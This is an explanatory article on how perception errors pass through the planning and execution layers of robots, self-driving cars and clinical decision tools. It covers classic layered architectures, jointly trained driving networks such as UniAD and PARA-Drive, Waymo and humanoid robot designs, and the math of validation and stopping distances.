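# How Errors Pass Between Perception, Planning and Execution in Layered AI Agents

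## What a layered agent is and what its layers pass to each other

An AI agent is a system that takes in information about its surroundings and acts on them to reach a goal. Examples include self-driving cars, warehouse robots and programs that operate a computer on someone's behalf. Many agents are built in layers, with a perception layer that works out what is there, a planning layer that decides what to do about it, and an execution layer that carries out the decision. Each layer has its own inputs and runs at its own pace. The interface between two layers is what one passes to the next, such as a list of nearby objects or a path to follow.

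A layer works from what it receives, and often has no other information about the situation. If a car's perception layer leaves a pedestrian off its list, the planning layer can work perfectly and still direct the car at that person. How far such an error spreads, and what stops it, depends on how the layers pass information to each other, so it helps to start with two concrete chains of layers.

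### A street and a blood test

Suppose a car drives down a street at 10 metres per second (36 km/h) and a pedestrian 30 metres ahead starts to cross. Cameras and laser scanners deliver pixels and distances. The perception layer turns these into a scene model, the car's current estimate of the objects around it and their positions, types and motion. The pedestrian's entry might describe a person 30 metres ahead and 4 metres to the right of the car's path, walking toward the path at 1.4 metres per second. A prediction step extends that motion and estimates that the person will enter the car's path in just under three seconds, about when the car will get there. The planner then computes a trajectory, a series of positions with a time for each, that slows the car. Finally, the executor layer converts the trajectory into commands for brake pressure and steering angle and keeps correcting both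 as the car responds.

Every handover loses information. The planner receives the pedestrian as a line in a list, but not the pixels. If the list has no objects in an area, it doesn't show whether perception had a clear or terrible view of that area, unless the interface includes a field for this. The executor receives only a slower trajectory, with no information about the pedestrian.

The steps also run at very different rates. *4D/RCS* (Albus, Huang and colleagues, 2002) gives the timings for one complete design, a reference architecture that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology wrote for the Army's unmanned vehicles. The last column gives distances at the same speed of 10 metres per second.

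| Step | What it hands on | New output | Distance the car covers meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cameras | Images | 30 times a second | 0.3 m |
| Scene model and prediction | Estimated and predicted states of objects | At about the sensors' rate | 0.3 m |
| Planner for the next minute | Waypoints 5 s apart | Every 5 s | 50 m |
| Planner for the next 5 seconds | Waypoints 0.5 s apart | Every 0.5 s | 5 m |
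| Planner for the next half second | Waypoints 0.05 s apart | Every 0.05 s | 0.5 m |
| Steering and braking control | Actuator commands | Every 0.005 s | 5 cm |

These are design values from 2002 for a military vehicle, and a modern robotaxi will have different ones, but they show how widely update rates can differ between layers. Just before its next update, a five-second plan is based on a scene that is half a second and five metres out of date, and by then the brake controller has run a hundred times.

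The hospital chain is slower and includes people. A nurse draws blood, a laboratory analyser measures the potassium in the sample, and the value goes into the patient record. Software reads the record, estimates a risk and displays a recommendation. The risk might be a dangerous heart rhythm, which potassium can cause when it is too high or too low. A clinician decides whether to accept the recommendation and writes an order, and the patient receives a drug. The measurement and record roughly correspond to perception, the risk estimate and recommendation to planning, and the clinician's order to execution.

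*Architectures for Building Agentic AI* (Nowaczyk, 2025) describes an agent that diagnoses overheating batteries in service vehicles, with separate parts for retrieving data, planning, checking and executing. It argues that the same layout would serve clinical decision support once designers swap the tools and adjust the policies. The argument rests on structure, and Nowaczyk does not test it on patients. The timing of feedback seems to me a large difference between driving and clinical care. A car's sensors observe the street many times a second, while the next potassium measurement, which would expose a mistake, may be hours away.

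 Put plainly, the car's loop closes in a fraction of a second and the hospital's in hours.

### Four designs and what each assumed about errors

Designers divide the work largely because its parts run on such different clocks. The textbook section *Hierarchical Control* has a homely example: someone may take a university course for the sake of a long career, but has to answer an exam question in minutes. Layers also keep each problem small. In the design by Albus and colleagues, the upper levels look far ahead in little detail and the lower levels look a short way ahead in great detail, so no part has to do both. Each plan has about ten steps whatever its horizon, and the number of levels therefore grows only with a logarithm:

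N ≈ log_k(P_H / P_L)

Here P_H and P_L are the longest and shortest planning horizons, and k is the number of steps in a plan. Two hours divided by a twentieth of a second is 144,000, so with k = 10 the formula gives about five. The worked example has six levels because the formula counts the jumps between levels, which leaves out the bottom level.

Layering also lets an engineer test one layer alone and replace it without changing the others, as long as the interface stays the same.

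Most of the vocabulary for layered agents still comes from four robotics designs, which make quite different assumptions about errors. The oldest is sense-plan-act. Sensors feed a world model, a planner turns the model and a goal into a plan, and an execution system carries the plan out. *On Three-Layer Architectures* (Gat, 1998) describes this flow as strictly one-way, which causes problems when the world changes during planning or a step has an unexpected result. In the second case, the remaining steps run even though they no longer fit the situation. Gat calls the symptom "running researcher syndrome" because someone has to chase the robot to press its emergency stop.

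SRI, a research institute in California, worked on a mobile robot called Shakey from 1966 through 1972, according to Nilsson (1984), in *Shakey The Robot*, and its engineers expected things to go wrong. *Monitored Execution of Robot Plans Produced by STRIPS* (Fikes, 1971) describes PLANEX1, an execution program for SRI's robot that allows for bad sensor data and failed actions. Before each action, the program looks for the latest point in the plan whose requirements the world model satisfies, and continues from there. If an action fails, that point stays the same, so the robot tries again. If part of the work is already done, the program skips it. If no point fits, it calls the planner.

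Fikes's example is a scenario worked out on paper. The robot has to push three boxes together, but its model contains three mistakes: one box is in the wrong place, another is left out, and a closed door is marked as open. The robot bumps into the missing box, takes a picture, adds the box to the model and tries again. It finds nothing where the model puts the misplaced box and corrects that entry too. The corrected model has two of the boxes side by side, so the program drops a push from the plan. Then the robot reaches the closed door, and the planner finds a route through two other doors. The robot recovers from all three mistakes, but PLANEX1 measures progress against the model, so a wrong entry stays wrong until the robot encounters the mistake, sometimes by bumping into an object.

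*A Robust Layered Control System for a Mobile Robot* (Brooks, 1986) introduces the subsumption architecture, which divides control by behavior rather than into perception, planning and execution. Each layer is a complete behavior with its own route from sensors to motors. The lowest layer avoids contact with objects, the next wanders about, and the one above that heads for distant places. A higher layer takes control by replacing signals inside a lower one for a set time. Because a higher layer has no effect unless it actively interferes, one that stalls or runs late does little harm, and the lower layers keep producing sensible if less ambitious behavior.

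Brooks reports that when faulty sonar readings produced a goal on the far side of a wall, the robot usually drove up to the wall and stopped where the pull of the goal and the push of the obstacle nearly cancelled. Another module then detected that the robot was idle and started a search for a new corridor. The robot could carry on even though no part of the system ever identified the sonar error.

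This protects better against a layer that sends no command than against one that sends a wrong command. A bad command from a higher layer still replaces the lower layer's command if it arrives on time, and the bottom layer has no other layer to fall back on. Gat points out that sonar pulses can glance off a smooth surface, so that no useful echo returns. A robot with no memory may then hit a wall that it had detected a moment before. Gat also quotes Hartley and Pipitone, who had tried the method and complained that upper layers interfere with the internal workings of lower ones, so engineers cannot design them independently. Independent design is one of the main reasons for having layers.

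The three-layer architecture keeps both the planner and the reflexes. Gat gave the standard account of it in 1998 but credits a 1989 thesis by James Firby with the earliest description. He says at least three groups reached similar designs more or less independently. A controller runs fast feedback loops between sensors and motors, a sequencer chooses which loop to run, and a deliberator does slow work such as planning. Gat sorts the three by memory: the controller keeps almost none, the sequencer keeps a record of the past, and the deliberator makes predictions about the future. ERGO, a European project on autonomous controllers for robots, reports that most autonomous space systems adopted this design.

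Gat assumes that controllers will fail, but requires that they "never fail to detect a failure", so that the sequencer or the deliberator can recover. Any memory in the controller should also expire after a fixed time, which limits how long a wrong memory can do damage. Detecting every failure is hard, though. A gripper can sense that it has closed on nothing, but a pedestrian detector has no comparable signal when it misses someone.

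In the Real-time Control System, which James Albus and colleagues developed over three decades, every level separates slow planning from fast reaction. *RCS* (Albus and Barbera, 2005) describes a planner that fills a buffer at its own pace and an executor that reads from it on a faster cycle. The executor compares the planned state with the estimated one. If the gap is close to zero, the subgoal (the intermediate target) is complete and the executor moves to the next one. If the gap is moderate, the executor applies ordinary feedback correction. A gap outside the permitted range triggers a prepared emergency action, such as stopping, while the planner computes a new plan. According to Albus and colleagues, the problem moves up a level only when all of these responses fail, so the fastest loop gets the first chance to correct every error.

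The scheme relies on errors appearing as a gap between what the system expected and what it observed. Many errors do, but a pedestrian missing from both the prediction and the processed observation leaves no gap to correct, unless the raw image differs enough from the predicted one to trigger an alarm.

Current systems mix these ideas, and some train all their layers together or pair a quick controller with a slower reasoning model. Nowaczyk holds that designs combining reaction with deliberation usually fail in the coordination between layers rather than inside a single layer, because authority is unclear or rules for the handover are missing. This is plausible, but the chapter gives no counts to support it.

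### Fault, error and failure

Engineers who study dependable computers distinguish between faults, errors and failures, words that ordinary speech treats as near-synonyms. The distinction makes it much easier to follow a mistake across an interface. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines a failure as the event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a later failure. A fault is the "adjudged or hypothesized" cause of an error, which means that somebody has to decide where the chain of causes begins. A fault can lie dormant for years before it causes an error, and many errors never cause a failure.

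Each component of a system is itself a system that provides a service to others, so the same definitions apply at every scale. In *Dependability and Resilience of Computing Systems*, Laprie presents the result as a chain in which a fault, once activated, becomes an error, the error propagates and becomes a failure, and the failure causes a fault in whatever depends on that service.

A pedestrian detector whose training images included few people in dark clothing is weak at detecting them, and this weakness is a dormant fault. One night a person in a black coat activates the fault. The error is that the detector's internal score for that person stays below the threshold. Perception fails when it sends the planner an object list without the person. For the planner, the incomplete list is an external fault. It causes an error in the planner's own state, which now marks the lane as free. The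 planner then fails by producing a trajectory that runs through the place where the person is walking. The executor follows this trajectory to the centimetre, with no fault in its motors or brakes.

Avižienis and colleagues add that an external fault can cause an error only if the receiving system already has a vulnerability, an internal weakness that lets the fault in. A planner that treats every gap in the object list as empty road has such a weakness, while one that slows down wherever the sensors have a poor view is less exposed to the same bad list. Engineers can therefore stop errors from spreading by improving either the perception layer's output or the way the planner handles it.

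The potassium value raises a different difficulty. Red blood cells contain a lot of potassium, and some of it leaks out if they burst while the nurse draws the sample. The analyser may then report 6.4 millimoles per litre for a patient whose true level is 4.2. That reading is correct for the sample in the tube, so the analyser has met its specification. The definition still counts this as a failure, because a service also fails when the specification did not adequately describe the system's purpose, which here was to tell the clinician about the patient.

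### What a layer can do with a bad input

A layer that receives a bad input can do five things with it:

- It can pass the error on, as when a planner receives a list without the pedestrian and plans straight through.
- It can mask the error, so that it disappears before it affects what the agent does, as when a tracker keeps a pedestrian in the scene model through one frame in which the detector missed them.
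- It can amplify the error, as when a slightly high potassium value crosses a threshold and produces a recommendation for urgent treatment.
- It can turn the error into one of another kind, as when perception files a pedestrian as a signpost and the prediction step, quite consistently, has the signpost stand still.
- It can detect the error, as when software compares a potassium of 6.4 with that morning's 4.2 and asks for a new sample, a job that designers often give to a separate runtime monitor.

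Gat describes Alfred, a small robot that was the only entrant to complete the maze event at a 1993 robot contest. Alfred followed walls by using a side-facing sonar to keep a steady distance. If it turned too far toward the wall, the sonar pulse glanced off and the wall seemed suddenly far away. The controller responded by turning further toward the wall, which kept the echo from coming back, so the robot's own movement amplified the error. The robot would carry on into the wall unless its safety routine stopped it.

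The repair added a filter that rejected any reading much longer than the last known distance, and Alfred steered by the heading from the last valid reading. This masked the error when the echo was lost briefly. If Alfred travelled more than two metres without a valid reading, it stopped, which amounts to detecting the error. The filter relies on the assumption that walls continue, so where a wall really did end, Alfred rejected correct readings for up to two metres.

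Alfred slowed down at once after any single obstacle reading, but sped up again only after a run of clear readings. This was sensible, since a false alarm delayed the robot a little and a false clear reading had little effect unless several came in a row.

A test of the simple wall-follower on recorded sonar data could easily have missed its flaw. This kind of test is called open-loop, and it scores a system's outputs against a recording. The recorded readings stay the same whatever the controller does, so a wrong turn cannot affect the next reading. Closed-loop testing lets each action change what the agent senses next, either in a simulator or in the world. Open-loop tests take few resources to run, can use large amounts of real data, and are good at finding errors inside one layer, but they are poor at finding errors that cause further errors by changing what the agent senses.

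A closed-loop simulator contains only the errors its designers thought to include. In Brooks's simulator, sonar beams could bounce off several walls, the readings carried noise to represent heat and humidity, and every turn and forward movement was off by up to 5 percent. Brooks thought anything less realistic leads to incorrect control algorithms. With these errors, the robot avoided the obstacles but did not reach its goals exactly. Its path planner judged arrival by adding up the robot's reported movements, so it could not detect the shortfall, and an open-loop test of its commands would have found nothing wrong with them.

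## How current driving systems and robots divide the work

Self-driving cars and robots still perceive, plan and execute, much as the designs of the 1980s and 1990s did. The interface between these layers has changed most. In a modular system, separately built layers exchange data that an engineer can read, such as a list of objects. In a jointly trained system, the layers exchange learned features, which are numbers that a neural network computes and whose meaning nobody specified. A fast–slow system pairs a quick layer for control with a slower model for reasoning, which passes down words or learned features. Waymo, the robotaxi company, uses all of these ideas in one vehicle.

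### What an object list leaves out

Suppose a modular car's perception layer reports a person standing at the edge of the lane. The person might be a pedestrian waiting to cross or a police officer stopping traffic. Object detectors typically output only a box and a class label, as Kapse (2026) notes in *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures*, and leave out context that could help later decisions. If both people arrive as the same box labeled "pedestrian", even a better planner has to treat them alike because it has no information to distinguish them.

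Information theory expresses this as an inequality. If the plan P depends on the scene S only through the list L, then

I(S; P) ≤ I(S; L)

where I measures how much one quantity reveals about another. The planner can use the list well or badly, but it can't recover facts about the scene that the list no longer contains.

Thresholds cause the same loss. A detector scores each candidate object and deletes those below some cutoff, say 0.4, so the planner receives neither a candidate scored 0.39 nor one scored 0.01. If the scores are good estimates of probability, the difference between them matters a great deal for planning. Suppose hitting a person is 1,000 times as bad as braking gently for nothing. Braking is then worthwhile whenever the chance of a person exceeds 0.1 percent, but the planner can't do this calculation for candidates the detector has deleted.

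An interface doesn't have to carry everything. The colour of a parked car rarely matters to a plan, and people can check a short list easily. Kapse counts engineers' ability to trace a malfunction to one module as a strength of modular systems. But leaving information out requires somebody to decide in advance what the planner will need.

### UniAD and PARA-Drive

Jointly trained systems leave more of that decision to training. The best-known early example is UniAD, which Hu, Yang and colleagues (2023) presented in *Planning-oriented Autonomous Driving*. It converts images from several cameras into a bird's-eye-view grid of 200 by 200 cells, with 256 learned numbers in each cell. A tracking module reads the grid and describes each road user with a "query" of 256 learned numbers, whereas a modular system would send a box. A mapping module does the same for lanes and crossings. One prediction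 module forecasts how each road user will move, and another predicts which areas will be occupied. The planner combines a query for the car itself with the grid to produce a path, then shifts the path away from areas predicted to be occupied.

The training signal from the final plan flows back through all of these modules, so a bad plan can change how the network perceives. The planner also gets information about the scene both through the queries and directly from the grid. Hu and colleagues show a case in which the tracker missed objects or badly misjudged their headings but the planned path stayed reasonable, an example of the planner masking an error, as described in the previous section.

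UniAD also trains its prediction module on the positions its tracker actually produces, including the errors. Hu and colleagues point out that most datasets for motion prediction supply perfect bounding boxes, which a car on the road never has. Since the true path may be physically impossible from a wrong starting point, they first smooth it into one that a vehicle could follow. This reduced the error in predicted end positions by 8.4 percent.

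They then used recorded drives from the nuScenes dataset to test which modules the planner needed. A planner with no intermediate tasks produced paths that overlapped another road user 0.773 percent of the time. Adding tracking, mapping and motion forecasting lowered the rate to 0.717 percent, and adding occupancy prediction lowered it to 0.430 percent. A network that trained all the tasks on shared features, but with a separate output branch for each, did worse than the planner alone, at 0.941 percent, so the connections between tasks mattered too.

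In *PARA-Drive*, a 2024 NVIDIA paper, Weng, Ivanovic and colleagues removed the connections between UniAD's modules one at a time. Removing the link that carried lane information to the motion forecaster lowered the collision rate from 0.40 to 0.30 percent, because the lane queries came from an early, noisy stage of the mapping module and joint training had not stopped that noise from spreading.

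Their most useful experiment for the information argument cut off the planner's direct access to the grid and gave the planner one other input at a time, always with a command such as "turn left". The path error is the average distance from the path the human driver took.

| What the planner received besides the command | Collision rate | Path error |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5.88% | 4.66 m |
| Boxes from motion forecasting | 0.97% | 1.10 m |
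| Learned queries from motion forecasting | 0.14% | 0.54 m |
| Finished map | 1.22% | 1.59 m |
| Learned queries from mapping | 0.20% | 0.58 m |
| Finished occupancy grid | 1.85% | 3.26 m |
| Learned queries from occupancy prediction | 0.38% | 0.78 m |

Replacing boxes with queries cut collisions to about a seventh. The queries had drawn on the bird's-eye-view grid, so they could carry facts about the scene that boxes have no fields for. When the planner kept its direct access to the grid, this advantage disappeared, and a finished map did slightly better than map queries. The planner seems to need only one detailed source of information about the scene, either the queries or the grid.

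Weng and colleagues then built a planner that reads the grid and takes nothing from the other modules. Those modules still improved planning during training because they shaped the grid. Without occupancy prediction, the collision rate rose from 0.20 to 0.64 percent, and without motion forecasting it rose to 0.60 percent. Leaving out mapping did not increase collisions, but it raised the share of planned points outside the correct lane from 1.20 to 3.03 percent. Engineers could switch the modules off after training, and the system then planned 2.77 times as fast as UniAD.

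An engineer can still turn on PARA-Drive's detector and read its list of objects, but the plan does not depend on that list. The list may include pedestrians that had no effect on the plan and omit others that had a large effect.

All these figures come from open-loop tests, and Weng and colleagues found serious flaws in how researchers had scored them. UniAD's scoring used a coarse grid and ignored which way the car was facing, so even the human drivers' recorded paths counted as collisions about 0.38 percent of the time. The rates that Hu and colleagues reported, from 0.430 to 0.941 percent, use UniAD's scoring, while the PARA-Drive results use a corrected method, so the two sets can't be compared directly. Even under the corrected method, a network with no perception, which knew only the car's own motion, had half UniAD's collision rate on the full set of recordings. Most recorded driving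 goes straight ahead, which hides how much perception helps. On turns and lane changes, the network's collision rate was 0.94 percent, compared with 0.15 percent for UniAD.

*End-to-End Autonomous Driving without Costly Modularization and 3D Manual Annotation* (2024) reports a collision rate of 0.43 percent at three seconds for a design that omits most of the modules, against 0.71 percent for UniAD. *Closed-Loop Aware Planning via Imitation-Free Speed Scoring for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports a closed-loop driving score of 45.12 for UniAD, which fell to 40.50 when the researchers trained it to judge possible speeds on several criteria. They attribute the drop to UniAD's planner, which compresses the whole scene into a single query. A new planner with a separate query for each criterion scored 59.44 with the same training objective. Evidently, a jointly trained network can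 also have an information bottleneck, and it is harder to notice than one in a list of boxes.

### Waymo's readable and unreadable interfaces

Waymo keeps both kinds of interface. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving*, from December 2025, describes a "foundation model" with three main parts.

The sensor fusion encoder combines data from cameras, radar and lidar (laser scanners) over time. It produces objects, semantic information and embeddings (learned features). This fast component supports quick reactions.

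The driving vision-language model (VLM) works from camera images. Waymo trained it using Google's Gemini and adapted it to driving, so it applies general knowledge to rare situations. Its output includes embeddings, text and written rationales, according to the talk *ML at Waymo* by Tsui (2026), who heads the company's machine-learning platform.

The world decoder takes in the output of both. It predicts what other road users will do, produces maps, and generates trajectories for the car, along with signals that help validate those trajectories.

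During training, the learning signal passes through the whole chain via the embeddings. The model also outputs objects, their attributes and road elements in readable form. Waymo uses these outputs to run its simulator, score driving, and check trajectories in a separate validation layer on board the car. The full model is too large for a car, so Waymo trains a smaller one with the same structure to imitate it.

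A pedestrian can therefore reach the decoder in two forms, as an object and as a pattern in the embeddings. If the object is missing, the decoder may still respond to the pattern, as UniAD's planner can through its grid. If the decoder fails to account for a pedestrian who is in the readable output, a separate check can compare the trajectory with that output. Having both forms helps much less when the encoder misses the pedestrian, since both come from the same encoder.

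Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles*, from August 2026, describes how the industry once built separate modules to detect pedestrians, track cars and read traffic lights. The company calls the result "modular spaghetti" and says it becomes unmaintainable at scale. Waymo now prefers a few large models, though it has not merged them into one.

### Robots that run at several speeds

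Humanoid robots show the fast–slow division most clearly, because balance and grip need corrections far more often than a large model can supply them. *Helix*, from the robot maker Figure, describes a system that controls a humanoid's upper body. The slow part, System 2, is a vision-language model with 7 billion parameters that runs 7 to 9 times a second. It condenses the camera image, the robot's state and a spoken or written command into one learned vector. The fast part, System 1, has 80 million parameters and turns that vector into movement commands 200 times a second, which is 22 to 29 commands for each System 2 update.

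Figure gives System 1 the same kinds of input as System 2, at a higher rate, so it can follow a cup that moves after System 2 has chosen it. If System 1 had only the vector, it would act on an old view of the scene. Figure also trains the two parts together, feeding them inputs from slightly different times. The gap matches the delay on the real robot, so System 1 learns to work with guidance that is a little out of date.

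System 1 cannot correct every error. It can correct its aim at the cup, but if System 2 has misunderstood which object the person wanted, the robot will complete the wrong task even with a good grip. An engineer cannot find that misunderstanding by inspecting the vector either, because it has no readable field that would show it.

Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* adds a layer below System 1, called System 0, which handles balance and contact 1,000 times a second. System 1 now sets targets for every joint, and System 0 makes about five corrections for each target. Figure trained System 0 in simulation on more than 1,000 hours of human motion and used it to replace 109,504 lines of hand-written code. The company argues that older robots were slow and brittle when switching between their separate controllers for walking and handling. Its main demonstration, a four-minute dishwasher task with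 61 actions in a row, shows that the layers can work together for that long but not how often they fail.

Google DeepMind makes the upper interface easier to read. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes a reasoning model, Gemini Robotics ER 2, that plans the steps of a task and tracks progress, and a separate action model that converts images and language into motor control. The reasoning model tracks when each step begins and ends so that it can retry a step that fails. Parada gives no update rates, but Hansen and Xu (2026) write in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* that robots must time their decisions to the physical world as well as reason accurately about space.

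In November 2026 the next version of the action model worked with a reasoning model on Mercedes-Benz production lines. A humanoid picked metal brackets out of bulk bins and placed them in order with a 96 percent success rate. 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), a Chinese news report, points out that Google had not disclosed the number of trials or the length of the task. The success rate also covers the whole system, so the failures could have come from a reasoning model that lost track of the order or from a hand that dropped a bracket, and each would need a different repair.

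### Does joint training remove errors or hide them?

Car developers disagree about how far to take joint training. According to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, Tesla, Wayve and Waabi are developing "end-to-end" networks that turn raw sensor data directly into steering commands, and they say these systems can reason in a humanlike way.

NVIDIA's PARA-Drive paper gives the technical case for joint training. Separate modules lose information through thresholds and filters. They are also trained for the wrong objectives, since a detector trained alone is rewarded for detecting well whether or not that helps the planner. Joint training addresses both problems, and the comparison of boxes with queries suggests that the gain can be large. The researchers still kept modules that engineers can switch on, because they accept that networks without modules are hard to interpret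 and verify. According to Pal (2026) in *Patronus*, NVIDIA's later Alpamayo 1.5 instead outputs a 6.4-second trajectory together with a written explanation.

An error can still pass through a jointly trained network. *ExpertAD* (2025) describes a scene where UniAD misses a traffic officer on the right and the car drifts toward the officer. The paper's modified version detects the officer and changes lanes safely. This is a single example chosen by researchers promoting an alternative, so it isn't evidence of how often such errors happen. But it shows that a wide interface doesn't help when the earlier stages fail to extract what matters.

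Joint training also makes the cause of an error harder to find. In a modular car, an engineer can open the object list, see that the officer is missing and start with perception. Learned features don't provide a list of objects to check. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, notes that even when a unified model performs well, it may be unclear which component is responsible. The evidence so far indicates that joint training removes some of the errors that narrow interfaces cause and teaches later stages to tolerate common mistakes, but makes the remaining errors harder to locate.

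Waymo's objection is mainly about that second effect. It argues that people can't easily understand how a pure end-to-end system reaches a decision, so such a system needs independent checks. Srikanth Thirumalai, who leads Waymo's onboard software, told Axios that the company had tried pure end-to-end systems and that they did not meet its safety standard at the scale it operates. Waymo reports less than a tenth as many serious-injury crashes as human drivers, which is a reason to take its view seriously. But that record reflects the whole system, including its sensors and maps, and does not show how a pure end-to-end car would have done on the same roads. Axios also notes that the standards Waymo recommends favour a company with its head start.

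An older argument for separate modules concerns how much data it takes to show that a system is safe. *On the Sample Complexity of End-to-end Training vs. Semantic Abstraction Training*, by Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2016) of the driver-assistance company Mobileye, considers a system that must fail with a probability of at most ε. A system that fails at twice that rate produces one failure in every 1/(2ε) examples on average. Testers who see far fewer examples than that will probably see no failure, so they can't tell the two systems apart. Validating a complete system therefore takes on the order of 1/ε examples, or about a billion for a failure rate of one in a billion.

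Now suppose that an accident requires T things to go wrong at once, such as a camera detector and a radar detector both missing the same car while that car is in a dangerous position. Call these events z₁ to z_T. If the earlier events make each later one at most c times as likely as usual, then

P(accident) ≤ c^T × P(z₁) × P(z₂) × … × P(z_T)

With three events that each have a probability of one in a million and c = 1.1, the bound is about 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁸. Testers can also estimate each probability separately. If they check ten million examples and none of the three events occurs, the paper's formula bounds the accident probability at about 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁷ with 99 percent confidence. If they treat the same examples as a single end-to-end test, the formula gives a much weaker bound of about 1.8 × 10⁻⁶.

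Almost everything here depends on c. If a camera detector and a radar detector each miss one car in a million, but always miss the same cars, then c is a million and the second detector adds nothing. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua assume a small c and argue for it case by case. They suggest, for instance, that cars in dangerous positions are close and therefore easier to detect. To measure c directly, testers would have to observe joint failures, which are so rare that the method was meant to avoid waiting for them.

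Multiplying failure probabilities also works only for parts that back each other up. A planner that uses whatever list it receives without checking it doesn't back up perception, so their failure probabilities add. For such chains, the paper gives a second bound, which sums the failures of the submodules and adds a remainder for accidents that happen when every submodule works. The paper assumes that this remainder is close to zero and gives a sudden tyre explosion as an example. The remainder would also include the case of the police officer at the start of this section, where perception correctly reports a person and the planner correctly applies its rules for pedestrians, but the car still drives past a signal to stop. Interface errors of this kind could make the remainder much larger than burst tyres do.

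The argument therefore supports redundancy more strongly than it supports modularity itself. A jointly trained driving system with an independent check could have some of the same benefit, if the two rarely fail together.

### When the fast and slow layers disagree

Waymo gives the example of a vehicle on fire ahead. The lanes beside it may be clear, so a fast layer that represents only objects and free space finds room to pass. The slow VLM recognises the fire and sends a signal that prompts the car to take another route or turn around. Neither layer has made an error in its own task, but the fast one has no way to represent the fire.

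The slow layer can also be wrong. Waymo considers VLMs too slow for real-time control and too weak in spatial awareness to drive on their own, so it treats their output as hints. A false report of fire causes an unnecessary detour, but a false report of a clear road could cause a crash. This suggests giving the slow layer more authority to increase the car's caution than to reduce it.

Pal built such an arrangement in simulation. A conventional planner runs 20 times a second, prepares up to six manoeuvres and blocks those that would come too close to an obstacle. NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1.5 then chooses one of the rest. The car drives at the lower of the speeds that the planner and the chosen manoeuvre allow, so the model can slow the car but can't make it go faster than the planner allows. Some emergency requests take effect only if the planner's calculations support them.

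Pal audited 36 simulated drives, with 39,207 control steps, and found that the two layers often failed to communicate. The car followed the default, staying in its lane, on 91 percent of steps, but this figure does not measure how often the layers agreed, because part of the cause was the software between them. The software matched only exact keywords, so when the model recommended "Nudge to the right", it fell back on the default. It also cut off the end of long prompts, which contained the list of manoeuvres, so the model sometimes never received its options. The check on emergency requests was never triggered. When the car got stuck, it requested an escape plan from the model, but five of eight such requests produced nothing usable. The car spent 23 percent of all steps waiting for a plan.

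These numbers come from one early system over 33 minutes of simulated driving, and most of the faults are fixable. The simulator gave the planner perfect information about nearby objects, so the test left out the hardest kind of disagreement between layers, which is over whether an object is there.

Delay is a more general problem. The model took 8.4 to 24 seconds to answer, with a median of 10.9. The simulation ran at about half speed, so the median answer was about 5 seconds old in simulated time. In that time, the car had travelled more than 40 metres at its cruising speed of 8.3 metres per second. An answer that contradicts the planner may therefore have been right when the model was queried but out of date when it arrived.

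Pal proposes an expiry time for each answer, though the system does not yet have one. For a road user at distance d, closing at speed v and able to accelerate at a, the earliest time of contact is

t = (−v + √(v² + 2ad)) / a

The answer stays valid for the shortest such time among all nearby road users, minus the time the model took to respond. For example, a car 40 metres away that is closing at 5 metres per second and could accelerate at 3 metres per second squared could arrive in about 3.8 seconds, so the system would have to discard an answer that took 5 seconds to produce. In busy traffic, the system would discard most answers from such a slow model, and the fast layer would be driving alone when advice is most useful. A slow layer that updates eight times a second, like Helix's, would rarely have this problem.

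## How a perception error reaches the planner

On a real road, unlike in Pal's simulator, the scene model is always slightly wrong, usually without affecting how the car drives. How much harm an error does depends on what prediction and planning do with the wrong entry. If perception misjudges the length of a truck by half a metre, the car drives no differently when the truck is parked across the street, but the same error can matter a great deal when the truck is directly ahead.

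### Five kinds of error

| Error | What prediction does with it | What the planner does |
|---|---|---|
| Missed object | Forecasts nothing | Treats the space as free |
| False object | Forecasts the motion of something that isn't there | Brakes or swerves for nothing |
| Wrong class | Forecasts motion typical of the wrong kind of object | Keeps clear of the wrong places |
| Wrong position or speed | Starts from the wrong point or extends the wrong motion | Brakes too late, too early or too gently |
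| Lost track | Has no past positions from which to estimate motion | May treat a moving object as still until a new history builds up |

Speed errors deserve more attention than their size suggests, because the position errors they cause grow with the length of the forecast. Over a three-second forecast, a speed error of one metre per second puts an object's predicted position three metres off, while an initial position error of one metre stays at about one metre.

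The categories also depend on the matching threshold. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues, 2026) matches a detection to a real object only if their centres are within 2 metres of each other. A car reported 2.1 metres from its true position therefore counts as one missed object and one false object, although a planner might easily cope with the error.

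### Perception error models

Since a modular planner works only from the scene model, an engineer who wants to study it can ignore how the perception errors arose and describe only the errors themselves. Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Control Analysis and Design for Autonomous Vehicles Subject to Imperfect AI-Based Perception*, write this perception error model as

PEM(W) = W + ε

where W is the actual world and ε stands for everything that perception gets wrong. The plus sign is loose, since a missed pedestrian is an entry removed from a list rather than a number added to one. The practical benefit is that a simulator can skip the cameras and neural networks and hand the planner the true scene with realistic errors in it.

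The model can only be as accurate as its description of ε. Yan and colleagues describe ε with Gaussian noise on the measurements and a Markov chain that switches detection on and off. In a Markov chain, the probability of the next state depends on the current one, so a detector that has just missed an object can be more likely to miss it again.

Whether misses cluster in consecutive frames matters more than the average miss rate. Suppose a detector runs ten times a second and misses a certain pedestrian in 5 percent of frames. If the misses are independent, the chance of missing the pedestrian in any given ten consecutive frames is about one in ten trillion. If instead each missed frame has a 90 percent chance of being followed by another, with the same 5 percent average, the detector loses the pedestrian about once every 20 seconds, and 39 percent of those gaps last a second or longer. A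 tracker that bridges one missing frame masks nearly all of the independent errors but very few of the persistent ones.

Detectors do worse in rain, at long range and with people in dark clothing, so an error model with one miss rate for all conditions will overestimate misses on easy roads and underestimate them on hard ones.

### What a second costs

A gap of one second can decide whether a car stops in time. At 15 metres per second (54 km/h), a car that brakes at 6 metres per second squared needs

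v² / 2a = 225 / 12 = 18.75 metres

to stop. Suppose a detector picks up a stationary object 30 metres ahead, but the brakes act only after a delay, perhaps because the tracker waits for several detections before it reports a new object. A delay of 0.5 seconds uses up 7.5 metres, and the car stops with 3.75 metres to spare. A delay of 1.0 seconds leaves only 15 metres for braking, and the car hits the object at about 6.7 metres per second.

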